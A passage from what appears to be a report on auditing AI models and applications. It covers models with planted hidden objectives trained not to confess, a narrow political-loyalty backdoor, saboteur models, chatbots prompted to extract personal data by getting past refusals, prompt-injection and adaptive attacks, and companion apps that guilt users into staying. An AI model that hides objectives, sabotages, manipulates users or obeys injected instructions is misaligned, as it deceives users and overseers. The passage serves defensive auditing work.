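| Builder | The system prompt tells the assistant to find out customers' incomes while handling refunds | A pass, because the assistant does what the builder wants |
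| Outsider | A customer uploads a receipt with text telling the assistant to pay | A failure, if the tests include such receipts and the assistant obeys them |

The supplier need not be the model provider. Someone who sells training examples or writes an add-on tool can plant a flaw too.

### Searching for a hidden objective

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a deliberate flaw to test whether other people can find it without knowing what it is. Several later experiments build on a game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. Their model had a hidden objective of reward hacking, and they trained it further to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

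According to the summary of the game in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), tools that read a model's internal activity could recover the objective, but asking the model about it directly never worked under realistic conditions. This matters a great deal to builders who rent a closed model, because they can't read its internal activity.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes a replay of the game with AI agents as the investigators. The agents could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its internals. In one example, an agent used the internal tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this. A single agent won only 13 per cent of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on an early guess. When many agents worked in parallel and the researchers pooled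 the agents' findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent.

Anthropic found that the internal tools and being able to search the training data were key to winning. The builder of the refund assistant has neither, so the same agents would presumably do worse in that position. Even the 13 per cent may overstate the agents' ability, because the researchers had also used this game to develop them.

### AuditBench

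One model with one hidden objective is not enough to compare methods, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 planted behaviours between them. Some flatter every user, some subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some pass off fake solutions to impossible programming problems as complete.

Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess. The researchers planted each behaviour using either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated it, or 40,000 invented documents describing a model that behaved that way.

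The investigator was an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its instructions told it to identify a planted behaviour. It could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and one correct guess was enough to succeed. These are some of the results, averaged over all the models:

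| Extra tool | Needs access to the model's internals? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | No | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes varied texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| A helper model sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, an automated auditor | No | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

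The best tools don't need access to the model's internals, but they do need the model to continue a raw text or write the user's side of a conversation, which a provider may not allow. A builder with only ordinary chat access should expect results closer to those in the first row.

Some tools made the agent worse. When researchers pushed the models towards honesty, the models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false reports.

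The agent's success also varied greatly between behaviours. With chat alone, it noticed a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but excessive deference to users in only 17. Ordinary chat rarely exposed a behaviour in which the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When the model had to write users' messages, though, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two versions of the model. A builder would have similar trouble detecting a refund assistant that quotes the right deadline only to a regulator, because few testers would think to write as one.

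How the researchers trained a model affected the agent's success at least as much as the choice of tool. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on the easiest kind of model, which had learned its behaviour from documents. On the hardest kind, which had learned from conversations and had the more effective training against confessing, it succeeded in 22.2 per cent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The lower figure is more relevant to a builder worried about a capable malicious supplier, because such a supplier can choose the training method.

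These rates suggest that an audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no flaw. If an auditor with ordinary chat access finds a planted behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time and never raises a false alarm, the auditor is only about 1.55 times as likely to find nothing in a model without the behaviour as in a model with it.

### A loyalty that questions did not expose

Lamerton and Roger planted a much narrower flaw. They fine-tuned three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 to encourage extreme, harmful actions that would benefit one particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views of that kind. With everyone else, the models were supposed to behave like ordinary assistants. The models showed the planted behaviour in about 70 per cent of test conversations that met the condition, and in at most 2.5 per cent of similar conversations that did not.

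The auditors could only query the models. They found nothing with five sets of fixed prompts, even when they knew the condition but not the politician. Once they knew the politician, direct questions exposed the loyalty in 10 to 17 per cent of replies, depending on the model's size. A builder is unlikely to have such a tip. Petri, which holds conversations instead of sending fixed prompts, also failed to distinguish the altered models from the originals until it had more information.

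Each zero in these results comes from 30 replies to ten prompts. By the 3/*n* rule, a method that scored zero could still work up to 10 per cent of the time, and the true limit is probably higher because replies to the same prompt aren't independent. Still, many methods and models gave the same result. Hiding the loyalty took only ordinary fine-tuning, without the cryptography used in provably undetectable backdoors.

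Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another model rate samples of the data for anything concerning, and it picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though less precisely than at higher concentrations. A shop that buys conversations to fine-tune its refund assistant can check them this way, but it cannot check the data used to train a closed model. More training is not a reliable cure either. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors can survive safety training, and that training against them can hide them instead of removing them.

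### Reading the worst conversations

The supplier can look for flaws with far better access. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested whether Anthropic's pre-release checks would catch a model that deliberately damaged the company's work. They trained three saboteurs, which did things like deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign models. Petri ran about 700 test scenarios and produced about 2,100 transcripts. A human researcher then had two hours to tell the saboteurs from the benign models, and classified all five correctly.

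Petri's own summaries and average scores identified only one of the three. It had recorded clear sabotage by the other two in individual transcripts, but that evidence was lost when Petri combined thousands of transcripts into a report. Even the benign models misbehaved erratically, so the averages were hard to tell apart. The human found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

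Builders can copy that part of the method. If the refund assistant's average politeness score is 96 per cent, somebody should still read the 20 worst conversations, because a rare planted behaviour would hardly change the average. The experiment is less reassuring about a supplier who carefully hides a flaw, since Treutlein and colleagues didn't train the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing. The saboteurs also mostly targeted Anthropic's own work, and the audit included scenarios resembling that work, whereas a supplier's audit may well not include anything like a refund conversation.

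### Chatbots designed to collect personal information

A malicious builder doesn't need to alter a model or hide anything in it. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, did it with system prompts alone. They made 12 chatbots by combining three open models with four sets of instructions:

- The benign chatbot had the default instructions for conversation.
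- The direct chatbot asked openly for personal information in every exchange.
- The user-benefit chatbot answered the user's request first and then asked for personal information.
- The reciprocal chatbot did the same, but also offered empathy, told short stories about other people's experiences and promised confidentiality.

The researchers randomly assigned the 502 participants to the chatbots, about 42 to each. Participants knew only that the study was about their experience of talking to a chatbot, and they could talk about anything. Afterwards the researchers explained the real purpose and let them withdraw their data.

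A program counted the pieces of personal information in each conversation. For the benign chatbots, most counts were close to zero. The direct and user-benefit chatbots collected the most, with no significant difference between them. The reciprocal chatbots collected less than those two but significantly more than the benign ones. More than 90 per cent of the people who talked to a malicious chatbot disclosed some personal information.

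Zhan and colleagues also tried a form that invited people to share personal data in return for a more personalised chat. Only 24 per cent disclosed anything, and 6 per cent answered every question, whereas over 80 per cent of the people talking to malicious chatbots responded to every request. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because people saw the form before any conversation, but the difference would matter to a fraudster whatever caused it.

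People most often disclosed their age, hobbies and country, which many would tell a stranger. They disclosed health conditions and income less often. The count is therefore a better measure of how readily people answered than of how much damage the answers could do.

### Whether the participants noticed

Many participants noticed that the direct and user-benefit chatbots asked too much. They rated both as riskier for their privacy than the other two kinds, and one person wrote, "I felt like I was being interrogated." Some protected themselves by being vague or lying. Zhan and colleagues could confirm that 40 participants had given false details, either by comparing their answers with the recruitment service's records or by spotting obvious inventions. Of these, 33 had talked to a direct or user-benefit chatbot.

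Participants were much less suspicious of the reciprocal chatbots. They trusted these chatbots about as much as the benign ones, found their questions just as relevant, and were no more likely to report giving false information. A few found the stories about other people artificial, but many enjoyed the conversation, and one compared it to chatting with a friend. This version collects fewer details, but they are more truthful, so a fraudster might well prefer it.

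Most of these chatbots did what their builders intended. A test suite based on that intention would pass the malicious chatbots and fail the benign ones for not asking enough.

The chatbots built on the small Mistral model were a partial exception. They asked for personal details in the first two or three exchanges, then often forgot their instructions and just answered the user's questions. A malicious builder would consider this a fault, and fixing it would make the chatbot more harmful. The largest model, Llama 3 70B, followed the instructions more consistently than Mistral and collected the most information of the three. Making models better at following instructions therefore helps dishonest builders as well as the honest builder of a refund assistant.

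All of the models refused a plain instruction to ask users for personal information, but rewording the system prompt got past this safeguard. Zhan and colleagues ran the same prompts on GPT-4o with invented user messages and got similar replies, so the problem wasn't limited to open models. Newer models may be harder to misuse this way, but no provider can simply forbid personal questions, because a careers adviser needs to know what job you have and a companion chatbot is expected to ask how you are.

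Independent testers could look for questions unrelated to the user's request. This would probably expose the direct chatbot, which asked people with ordinary problems where they lived and then in which part of the city. It might not expose the reciprocal chatbot, whose questions fitted the conversation. The system prompt would immediately reveal either chatbot's purpose, and a record of where the answers went might too, but users can't see either one.

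The trial covered a single conversation per person, so it can't show whether people become more careful or more trusting over several weeks. Participants may also have trusted a chatbot more because they used it in a research study. Zhan and colleagues reply that this wouldn't explain the large differences between the four kinds of chatbot. That seems right, but people might still reveal less to a chatbot from an unknown company than they did in the study.

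### Tests of prompt injection

An outsider can attack an application without access to its model or system prompt if the application reads text that the outsider can write. In a typical test of this attack, called prompt injection, the application does an ordinary job for a user, such as booking a trip, and while doing it reads a document or message containing the outsider's instructions. The tester records whether the application finishes the job and whether it follows those instructions.

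*Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on an AI model intended to run on people's own devices, describes a current test of this kind called Siren AgentDojo. It has 97 ordinary tasks in banking, travel, office work and online shopping, and 35 malicious ones, such as stealing data or moving money without permission. Together they make up 949 attempted attacks. An attacking model, Claude Opus 4.6, gets up to six tries at each and revises its approach after every failure. Fixed rules then produce two figures:

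- attack success rate = attempts in which the application carries out the malicious task ÷ all attempts
- utility = attempts in which the application completes the user's task despite the attack ÷ all attempts

The attacker gets several tries, so the attack success rate isn't the chance that a single message will work. The 949 attempts also reuse the same 97 ordinary tasks and 35 malicious ones, so they aren't independent tests.

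The test needs both figures because attacks fail against an agent that does nothing. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports trials on the original AgentDojo in which no attack succeeded, but the records showed that the agent had often put off financial actions whose details were vague. The researchers therefore added trials with instructions that encouraged the agent to act on its own, which reduced this inaction. They also measured utility without attacks, since a defence can hinder honest customers even then.

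*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises existing benchmarks for a related reason. The agent can usually decide how to complete its task from the user's request alone, so a defence can score well by refusing to act on anything in a document. The survey says this creates a "false sense of security". The refund assistant couldn't use such a defence, because it has to read the purchase date on the receipt before deciding whether to pay.

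### When the attacker adapts

Defences usually do better against a fixed list of attacks than against an attacker who adapts after failing. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on AgentDojo's tasks, using the most successful attack of each type against each defence. On a small model, Qwen3-4B, fixed attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time on average and adaptive ones 41.8 per cent. On a somewhat larger Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Defences that did best against the fixed attacks let through as many as half of the adaptive ones. The paper also proposes a new defence, so its researchers had some incentive to show that the old ones were weak.

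Other researchers have found the same problem, though. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one study whose adaptive attacks got past 12 defences, and another that defeated all eight defences it evaluated. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) attributes the problem to reusing old lists of attacks that worked on earlier models. It recommends testing defences against strong adaptive attackers, including people. Such tests are expensive, and a small builder probably can't afford one for every release, but it could at least avoid treating a pass on a published list of attacks as proof of security.

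*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defence set-ups against a program that tried to make an application reveal secrets placed in it, adapting its attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that didn't fail was a filter in ordinary code that checked each reply before the user saw it. It let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks, though these weren't independent tests because later attacks built on earlier ones.

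A filter like this works well when the builder knows exactly what a reply must not contain. It can't detect an unjustified refund from the wording of a reply. To catch those refunds, the builder needs the refund tool to check the date and amount.

### How realistic planted flaws are

In all these experiments, researchers designed the flaw or the attack, so they could count what an auditor missed, which is impossible in an audit of a real product. But a planted flaw can be easier or harder to find than a real one, and it's often unclear which.

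Sheshadri and colleagues give a reason why planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that develop during a model's main training. Training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small part of its internals in a way that tools can often read, whereas a problem from main training may be more spread out. The invented documents used in AuditBench may have made planted flaws even easier to find, since the models trained on them were the easiest to audit.

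Tests on models with planted flaws can also underestimate how useful an auditing tool is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 models that earlier researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule when making decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The training had damaged the models' ordinary conversation and made their reasoning look unnatural. One model had learned to answer only yes or no, so it gave an auditor no explanation to work with. In a separate collection of 19 models, one tool for reading internal activity worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge. Testing that tool on damaged models could therefore make it look less useful than it would be on a real product.

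A realistic flaw may also be accidental. Wang and colleagues trained models to take shortcuts in medical questions, such as leaning towards rheumatoid arthritis when the patient was a woman, or towards a low dose when the patient was Asian. They chose these biases because a medical model might pick them up from its training data without anyone intending it. If a hospital found the same shortcut in a diagnosis program it had bought, it would have good reason to stop using the program, but it couldn't tell from the shortcut alone whether anyone had put it there on purpose.

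## Audits of live model services and applications

The refund assistant relies on a commercial model service every time a customer writes, so it makes sense to begin an audit of the live product by checking whether the service still runs the model the builder tested.

### ChatGPT in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT. They asked each version whether 1,000 numbers were prime and told it to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, about what guessing would achieve, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent. GPT-4's average response shrank from 638 characters to 4 because the June version skipped the reasoning and gave only the answer.

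The first version of the study tested only prime numbers and found a more dramatic fall in GPT-4's accuracy, from 97.6 to 2.4 per cent, which is the result given in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a commentary on that version, objected that the test couldn't show a loss of ability. It reports a second test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. GPT-4 had called almost every number prime in March and almost every number composite in June. On this view, neither the March nor the June model could test whether a number was prime, and only the default guess had changed.

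The revised study has 500 primes and 500 composites, but this may not answer the objection. The commentary's composites had no factors below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about two-thirds of which end in an even digit or a 5. A model that called those numbers composite and all others prime would score about 84 per cent on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 in March. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and found the reasoning mostly sound, but in another answer the model failed to notice that 4323 is a multiple of 3.

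A builder depends on behaviour, though, as the commentary also points out. The June version of GPT-4 tended to add explanatory text around its code. The code may have been as good as before, but an application that ran each reply directly as a program would have stopped working. Similarly, if an update made the refund assistant's model answer more briefly, the model might stop comparing the dates before deciding.

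The models in the study are now outdated, but builders still have to rerun their regression tests whenever the model they use changes. Many providers let builders choose a dated version, so they at least know when the model changes. According to the commentary, OpenAI kept each dated version available for only a few months in 2023.

### Faults that the provider's tests missed

Choosing a dated version of a model doesn't prevent every change, because the provider can also alter the software that runs it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model at first, but after a routine change to how the company spread its traffic, it affected 16 per cent in the worst hour. Another bug occasionally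 put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.

The company's own evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because the models often recovered from isolated mistakes. The misrouting also tended to persist for the same user, so some people kept getting worse responses while others noticed nothing. A builder who ran 300 tests on an unaffected route would have found no problem.

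In April 2026 the company investigated new complaints, this time about its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes:

- In March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool respond faster.
- A bug in a cost-saving feature repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions.
- An instruction in the system prompt to keep replies short made the model worse at programming.

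The first change was a deliberate trade-off, announced to users in the tool. The second was an error, and the third was intended but had an effect that weeks of internal testing had missed. All three led to much the same complaint, that Claude had become less intelligent. The service that builders rent directly was unaffected, so an audit of it would have found nothing wrong with the model, even though users of the tool were right to complain.

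Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. The two accounts are detailed enough to make an accidental cause plausible, but the company wrote them, and outsiders can't check them against its records.

### Comparing a service with the original model

If a company sells access to a model that someone else trained, an auditor can compare its replies with those of the original. Exact comparison doesn't work, because the same model gives different replies on different runs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compare two collections of replies to the same prompts. For any two replies to a prompt, their test counts the positions at which both have the same character. It then computes

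*D* = average agreement within the original's replies + average agreement within the service's replies − 2 × average agreement between the two collections

If the service runs the original model, its replies should match the original's as often as the original's match each other, and *D* should be close to zero. Suppose two replies from the original match at 30 positions on average, two from the service at 34, and one from each at 25. Then *D* is 30 + 34 − 2 × 25, or 14.

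To test whether chance could produce such a value, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two collections many times and recalculate *D* each time. If fewer than 1 per cent of the shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the difference is significant at the 1 per cent level. *D* is an estimate of the maximum mean discrepancy. Other measures of agreement are possible, but counting matching characters or word fragments needed the fewest samples.

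In simulations, Gao and colleagues compared original models with versions that had a hidden watermark or had been quantised, meaning compressed by storing their weights less precisely to save money. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test detected a typical alteration 77.4 per cent of the time.

They then examined 31 services from nine companies, each offering one of four open models published by Meta. A service failed only if it differed both from Meta's full-precision weights and from the common 16-bit version. Eleven failed, whereas chance alone would produce fewer than one failure on average at the significance level they used. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

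Every service from the search company Perplexity failed. One was as far from Meta's original as an entirely different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, but that doesn't prove Perplexity swapped the model. The service's replies varied less than the original's, which could result from a different setting for how randomly the model picks its words. When asked to continue a passage about a book of interviews, it gave the same publisher and year in all three published examples.

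Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could alter the replies. One of them, Together.ai, mentioned quantisation but passed every test. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together.ai.

Nobody outside the provider has a closed model's original weights. An auditor can compare a reseller with the provider's official service, but has nothing independent to compare the official service with. The builder of the refund assistant can still save a few hundred replies today and run the same test against new ones next month. That would detect a change, but it would not show whether the model was the advertised one at the start.

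### A supplier who expects the test

Gao and colleagues' test works less well when a supplier cheats on only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed replies from an original model with some from a compressed copy. When a fifth of the replies came from the copy, the test did no better than chance. For smaller models, it rarely detected the copy even when all the replies came from it. Programs trained to recognise a model by its style were right about half the time, also no better than chance.

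A dishonest supplier could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Asking the model its name doesn't help either, because the supplier can use a system prompt to make it give a different one.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for how many questions an auditor needs when a supplier swaps the model on only some requests:

*m* = ln(1/*δ*) / (*εq*)

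Here *ε* is the share of requests that go to the substitute, *q* is the chance that one of its answers reveals the substitution, and *δ* is the chance of missing the substitution that the auditor will accept. If one request in ten goes to the substitute and half its answers are revealing, an auditor who asks 60 questions has a 5 per cent chance of seeing no revealing answer. If only one answer in 20 is revealing, the auditor needs 600 questions. The same arithmetic applies to a rare fault in the refund assistant, and it too fails if the supplier can tell which requests are tests. If the genuine model sometimes gives the revealing answer as well, one such answer doesn't prove substitution.

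Cai and colleagues consider two stronger checks. The first uses the probability that the model assigned to each word, which some services report. These probabilities are much more sensitive to a change in the weights than the words are. But the auditor needs a copy of the original model for comparison, and the supplier can stop reporting the probabilities. The second uses secure hardware to certify which model is running. In their trial, this reduced total output by less than 3 per cent with 64 simultaneous requests, so the slowdown is not much of an objection. However, the supplier has to install the hardware, and a dishonest supplier has little reason to do so.

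### Resellers of well-known models

Some resellers offer models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the official service is unavailable. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, found 17 of these "shadow APIs" used in 187 research papers. They tested eight models from each of three resellers, using a program that sends a set of questions and compares the answers with a database of known models to find the closest match. Of the 24 models tested, 11 matched a different model from the one advertised, and three more matched the right one but less closely than expected.

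One reseller charged 9 per cent more than OpenAI for GPT-4o-mini, but its replies looked like those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Two services sold as GPT-5 loosely matched another small model, GLM-4-9B, yet they scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the real GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition, which a model of that size could hardly manage. Perhaps the program picked the wrong model, or the resellers used the small one for only some requests.

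The reverse happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three resellers' versions matched the right model, yet they answered only about 37 per cent of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8 per cent for the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the genuine model with its reasoning reduced or switched off to save money. A hospital that checked only the model's identity would have missed the drop in accuracy.

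Zhang and colleagues call a mismatch between the advertised and the detected model a "deceptive model claim", but say the term doesn't establish the operator's intent. That caution is sensible, since a reseller may itself have been cheated by another reseller.

Newer methods are cheaper and probably more accurate. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask about facts so obscure that they are at the limit of what a model has learned. A model often gives the same wrong answer every time, and other models are less likely to make the same mistake. This method flagged 7 of 28 services on six platforms.

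In 46 trials on services known to be honest, Fang and colleagues had no false alarms. By the 3/*n* rule, the false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6.5 per cent, so one or two of the seven may be false alarms. A check of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, cost about 67 cents once the reference answers were ready.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use even simpler questions, such as asking a model to pick a random number. Models pick some numbers more often than others, and 250 requests were usually enough to tell 16 models apart. They estimated the cost of an audit for four of the models, and it was less than five cents for each, which a small shop could afford every day.

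### One difference, several explanations

All these tests measure a difference in replies, which can have quite different causes:

| Cause | Example | Evidence that would help confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Compression to save money | Together.ai's disclosed quantisation | The supplier's documentation and deployment records |
| Changed settings | Less reasoning by default in Claude Code | Release notes, or a repeat test with the old setting |
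| Engineering error | Anthropic's misrouted requests | Server logs that show when the fault began and who noticed |
| Fraud | A reseller knowingly bills for an expensive model and supplies a cheap one | Routing rules, and invoices from the reseller's own supplier |

Miao and colleagues found that even small changes to a service's configuration can cause their test to raise a false alarm when the model is the right one, and they say the test alone cannot identify the cause. Compression is also hard to identify because, according to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, whether a test detects it depends on both the model and the questions.

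*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to distinguish honest differences in settings from the use of a substitute model for some requests. A different setting tends to shift all the replies a little, whereas partial substitution leaves most replies normal and makes a few very unlikely for the advertised model. Checking for this difference should reduce false accusations. But Anthropic's misrouting bug also affected only some requests, so the pattern alone doesn't show whether a substitution was fraud or error.

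It would be more incriminating if a service behaved better when it detected a test. To check a reseller for this, an auditor could send it well-known benchmark questions and new ones of equal difficulty, after confirming that the official service does equally well on both. If the reseller matched the official service only on the well-known questions, neither compression nor a bug would easily explain the difference. Stored answers might, so the auditor should also try rewording the well-known questions.

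### Application stores

Many applications built on models reach their users through stores. OpenAI's GPT Store offers custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with instructions added by a builder and sometimes tools called Actions that exchange data with outside services. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) covers 119,274 custom GPTs and 4,592 Actions. Nearly half of the Actions collected at least five kinds of data, and a fifth collected more than ten. Several collected passwords, which OpenAI forbids.

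Only 5.8 per cent of the Actions clearly disclosed in a privacy policy what they collected. A language model compared the policies with the data collected, so its errors affect the figure. Even if the model missed half of the clear disclosures, the true share would be about 12 per cent.

Missing disclosures are so common that they are weak evidence of bad intent. Most of these builders probably copied a standard policy or never wrote one. Collecting passwords is more suspicious, but a careless builder might ask for one just to log the user in to another service. An investigator would want to know where the password went and what happened to it there.

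Some builders openly state a purpose that the store forbids. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) reports that a search for "girlfriend" brought up several romantic chatbots, although OpenAI's rules banned GPTs for romantic relationships. A reviewer could tell what these chatbots were for without testing them. If a store blocks the word, builders can switch to a synonym, and a reviewer then has to read the chatbot's instructions or talk to it.

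Breaking a store's rules is also different from doing harm. A romantic chatbot that is honest about what it is may be harmless even if it breaks a rule. *On the (In)Security of LLM App Stores* (2024) found that two stores, Coze and Cici, had no usage guidelines for builders, so an audit that counted breaches would find none there, even among harmful applications. These three studies date from 2024, and the stores may have changed their rules and enforcement since.

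### Services sold to criminals

Criminal services such as WormGPT are applications too, often built on a rented or downloaded model, as legitimate ones are. *Malla* (2024), named after its term for malicious services built on language models, describes how the trade works. A seller either misuses a public model service or takes an "uncensored" open model, which lacks the usual refusals, and adds a simple interface. Buyers find the listing, pay on the seller's website and use the product to write harmful code, scam emails or fake web pages.

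The seller of a scam-email service has to advertise its purpose to attract the right customers, so his intent is unusually easy to establish. The builder of the fake bank help desk wants victims to think it is genuine, so his public description is not evidence of what he intends.

If the seller rents the model, the provider may see his system prompt and his buyers' requests, and can close his account. If he runs an open model on his own computers, no provider can cut him off, so investigators have to go after the website, the payments or the seller himself. In either case, an auditor who tests only the model may learn little, because a request for a polite email about an unpaid invoice looks ordinary to anyone who hasn't seen the list of recipients.

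### Add-ons that act out of sight

Talking to the assistant is an even worse way to find a malicious add-on. Suppose the shop installs a connector that lets its refund assistant send emails, and the connector's author has added one line of code that sends him a hidden copy of each message. The assistant writes the right email, the customer receives it, and the log shows a successful call to the email tool. The builder could run every test in the refund table and see nothing wrong, because the connector makes the copy after the model has finished.

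Someone who reads the code would find a fixed address that should not be there. The builder can also trace the data, which works even when the code is long or deliberately confusing. The builder runs the connector on an isolated computer, sends a message containing an invented customer's name, and records every outside address that the connector contacts. If the name goes anywhere other than to the intended recipient and the shop's own email company, the builder has found either a leak or a service that nobody mentioned.

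Both methods have gaps. The builder can't read code that runs on the author's server, or see what that server does with a message it legitimately receives. An author can publish a harmless version, wait until people trust it and add the extra line in an update, so each new version needs its own review. The author might also copy only messages that contain the word "password", or wait a month before copying any. A short trace would then show no copying, but the condition would still be in the code.

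Other add-ons consist mostly of text. A skill is a set of written instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task, sometimes with small programs attached. A harmful skill might tell the agent to download and run a file as a routine first step. A tester who asks the agent ordinary questions may never trigger the skill, but a reviewer who opens it can see the instruction immediately. The reviewer should also check what the downloaded file does, since the skill itself may contain only a link to the harmful code.

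Auditors can also learn more about purpose from these methods than from a conversation. If a connector records all messages in a file on the shop's own computer, its author may have forgotten to remove a debugging feature. That explanation is much less plausible if the connector sends the messages to the author's private address and hides the copy from the sender.

### Companion apps and goodbyes

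The hardest cases are applications whose questionable behaviour is easy to see but might be unintended. Companion apps offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, and their makers earn more if people stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined what these chatbots do when a user tries to leave. A language model played the user and, after the chatbot's fourth reply, sent a natural farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each of six apps, and people then checked them for emotional manipulation.

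The manipulative replies used six tactics. In one, the chatbot implied that the user's leaving would hurt it. In another, it pressed the user with questions that seemed to demand an answer. In a third, it carried on as though the user had not said goodbye.

Sending the same kinds of farewell to every app makes comparison fairly easy, and people are better than a word filter at recognising a guilt trip. The sample is large enough to detect common behaviour, but by the 3/*n* rule, an app with no manipulative replies in 200 could still produce them up to 1.5 per cent of the time. The simulated user is a weakness, since an app may reply differently to somebody who has talked to the same companion for months than to a stranger who leaves after a few messages.

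A chatbot's replies alone can't show that the company designed it to keep users from leaving. On platforms such as Character.ai, users write many of the characters, and a character described as a jealous girlfriend will probably object to goodbyes whatever the company wants. The model may also have learned to do this from fiction, or training that rewards replies people like may have encouraged it unintentionally, much as OpenAI's GPT-4o became too flattering after an update in April 2025.

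A difference between apps would be more informative. Suppose two companies' chatbots had similar characters and the same underlying model, but the first company's let users leave and the second's rarely did. The second company's instructions or training would be the likely cause, though the company might not have intended the behaviour.

Longer conversations after a manipulative reply wouldn't settle whether the company intended the manipulation, since profit alone is weak evidence of intent and people may stay to argue or out of politeness. An investigator would learn more from the system prompt and the company's own trials. If the company had compared two replies to users saying goodbye, found that the one that made them feel guilty kept them talking longer, and chosen it for that reason, it would have intended the effect even if nobody had written an instruction to manipulate. If it had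 never examined how the app responds to goodbyes, the behaviour could have begun by accident. That explanation would be less convincing if the company left the replies unchanged after researchers had shown them to it.

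## Incident counts and reports of deliberate misuse

Audits cover only the applications that somebody chose to examine. Incident databases collect cases in which an AI system has already harmed someone. In counts based on these databases, the share of harm that is deliberate ranges from 8 per cent to more than half, depending on which incidents are included and how intent is defined.

### How an incident gets into a database

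The AI Incident Database takes reports from the public and from experts, and groups those that describe the same event. Many of its first records came from a research assistant who searched the web for key words from a list of known cases and read the promising results on the first three pages. The database covers what it calls "public incidents", not everything that people in the industry know about. Editors compile a second collection, the AIAAIC Repository, by hand. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that groups news reports about AI harms and hazards.

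In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined all three. They had a language model discard OECD reports in which no harm occurred or AI played no part, and then judge which records described the same incident. That left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD's monitor.

Their counting rule treats one harmful event, or one continuous episode with the same system and the same party, as a single incident. An outdated document that makes the refund assistant wrongly refuse 400 customers therefore counts as one incident, while 400 fraudsters who each clone one voice count as 400, if the press reports them all. Counting incidents rather than victims can thus make accidents look rarer relative to crimes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists how to treat recurring failures and whether to count near misses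 as unsettled questions.

### Forty-three per cent or eight

A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each incident's records and linked articles and assigned the labels, with a quotation to support each one. A smaller model independently labelled a tenth of the incidents, and a person labelled 100. The person's labels agreed closely with the main model's (kappa = 0.92).

The study's purpose was to compare incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Only 1,901 incidents involved a company with suitable filings from before and after the event, and these look very different from the whole collection:

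| Kind of risk | All 9,001 incidents | The 1,901 matched to filings |
|---|---|---|
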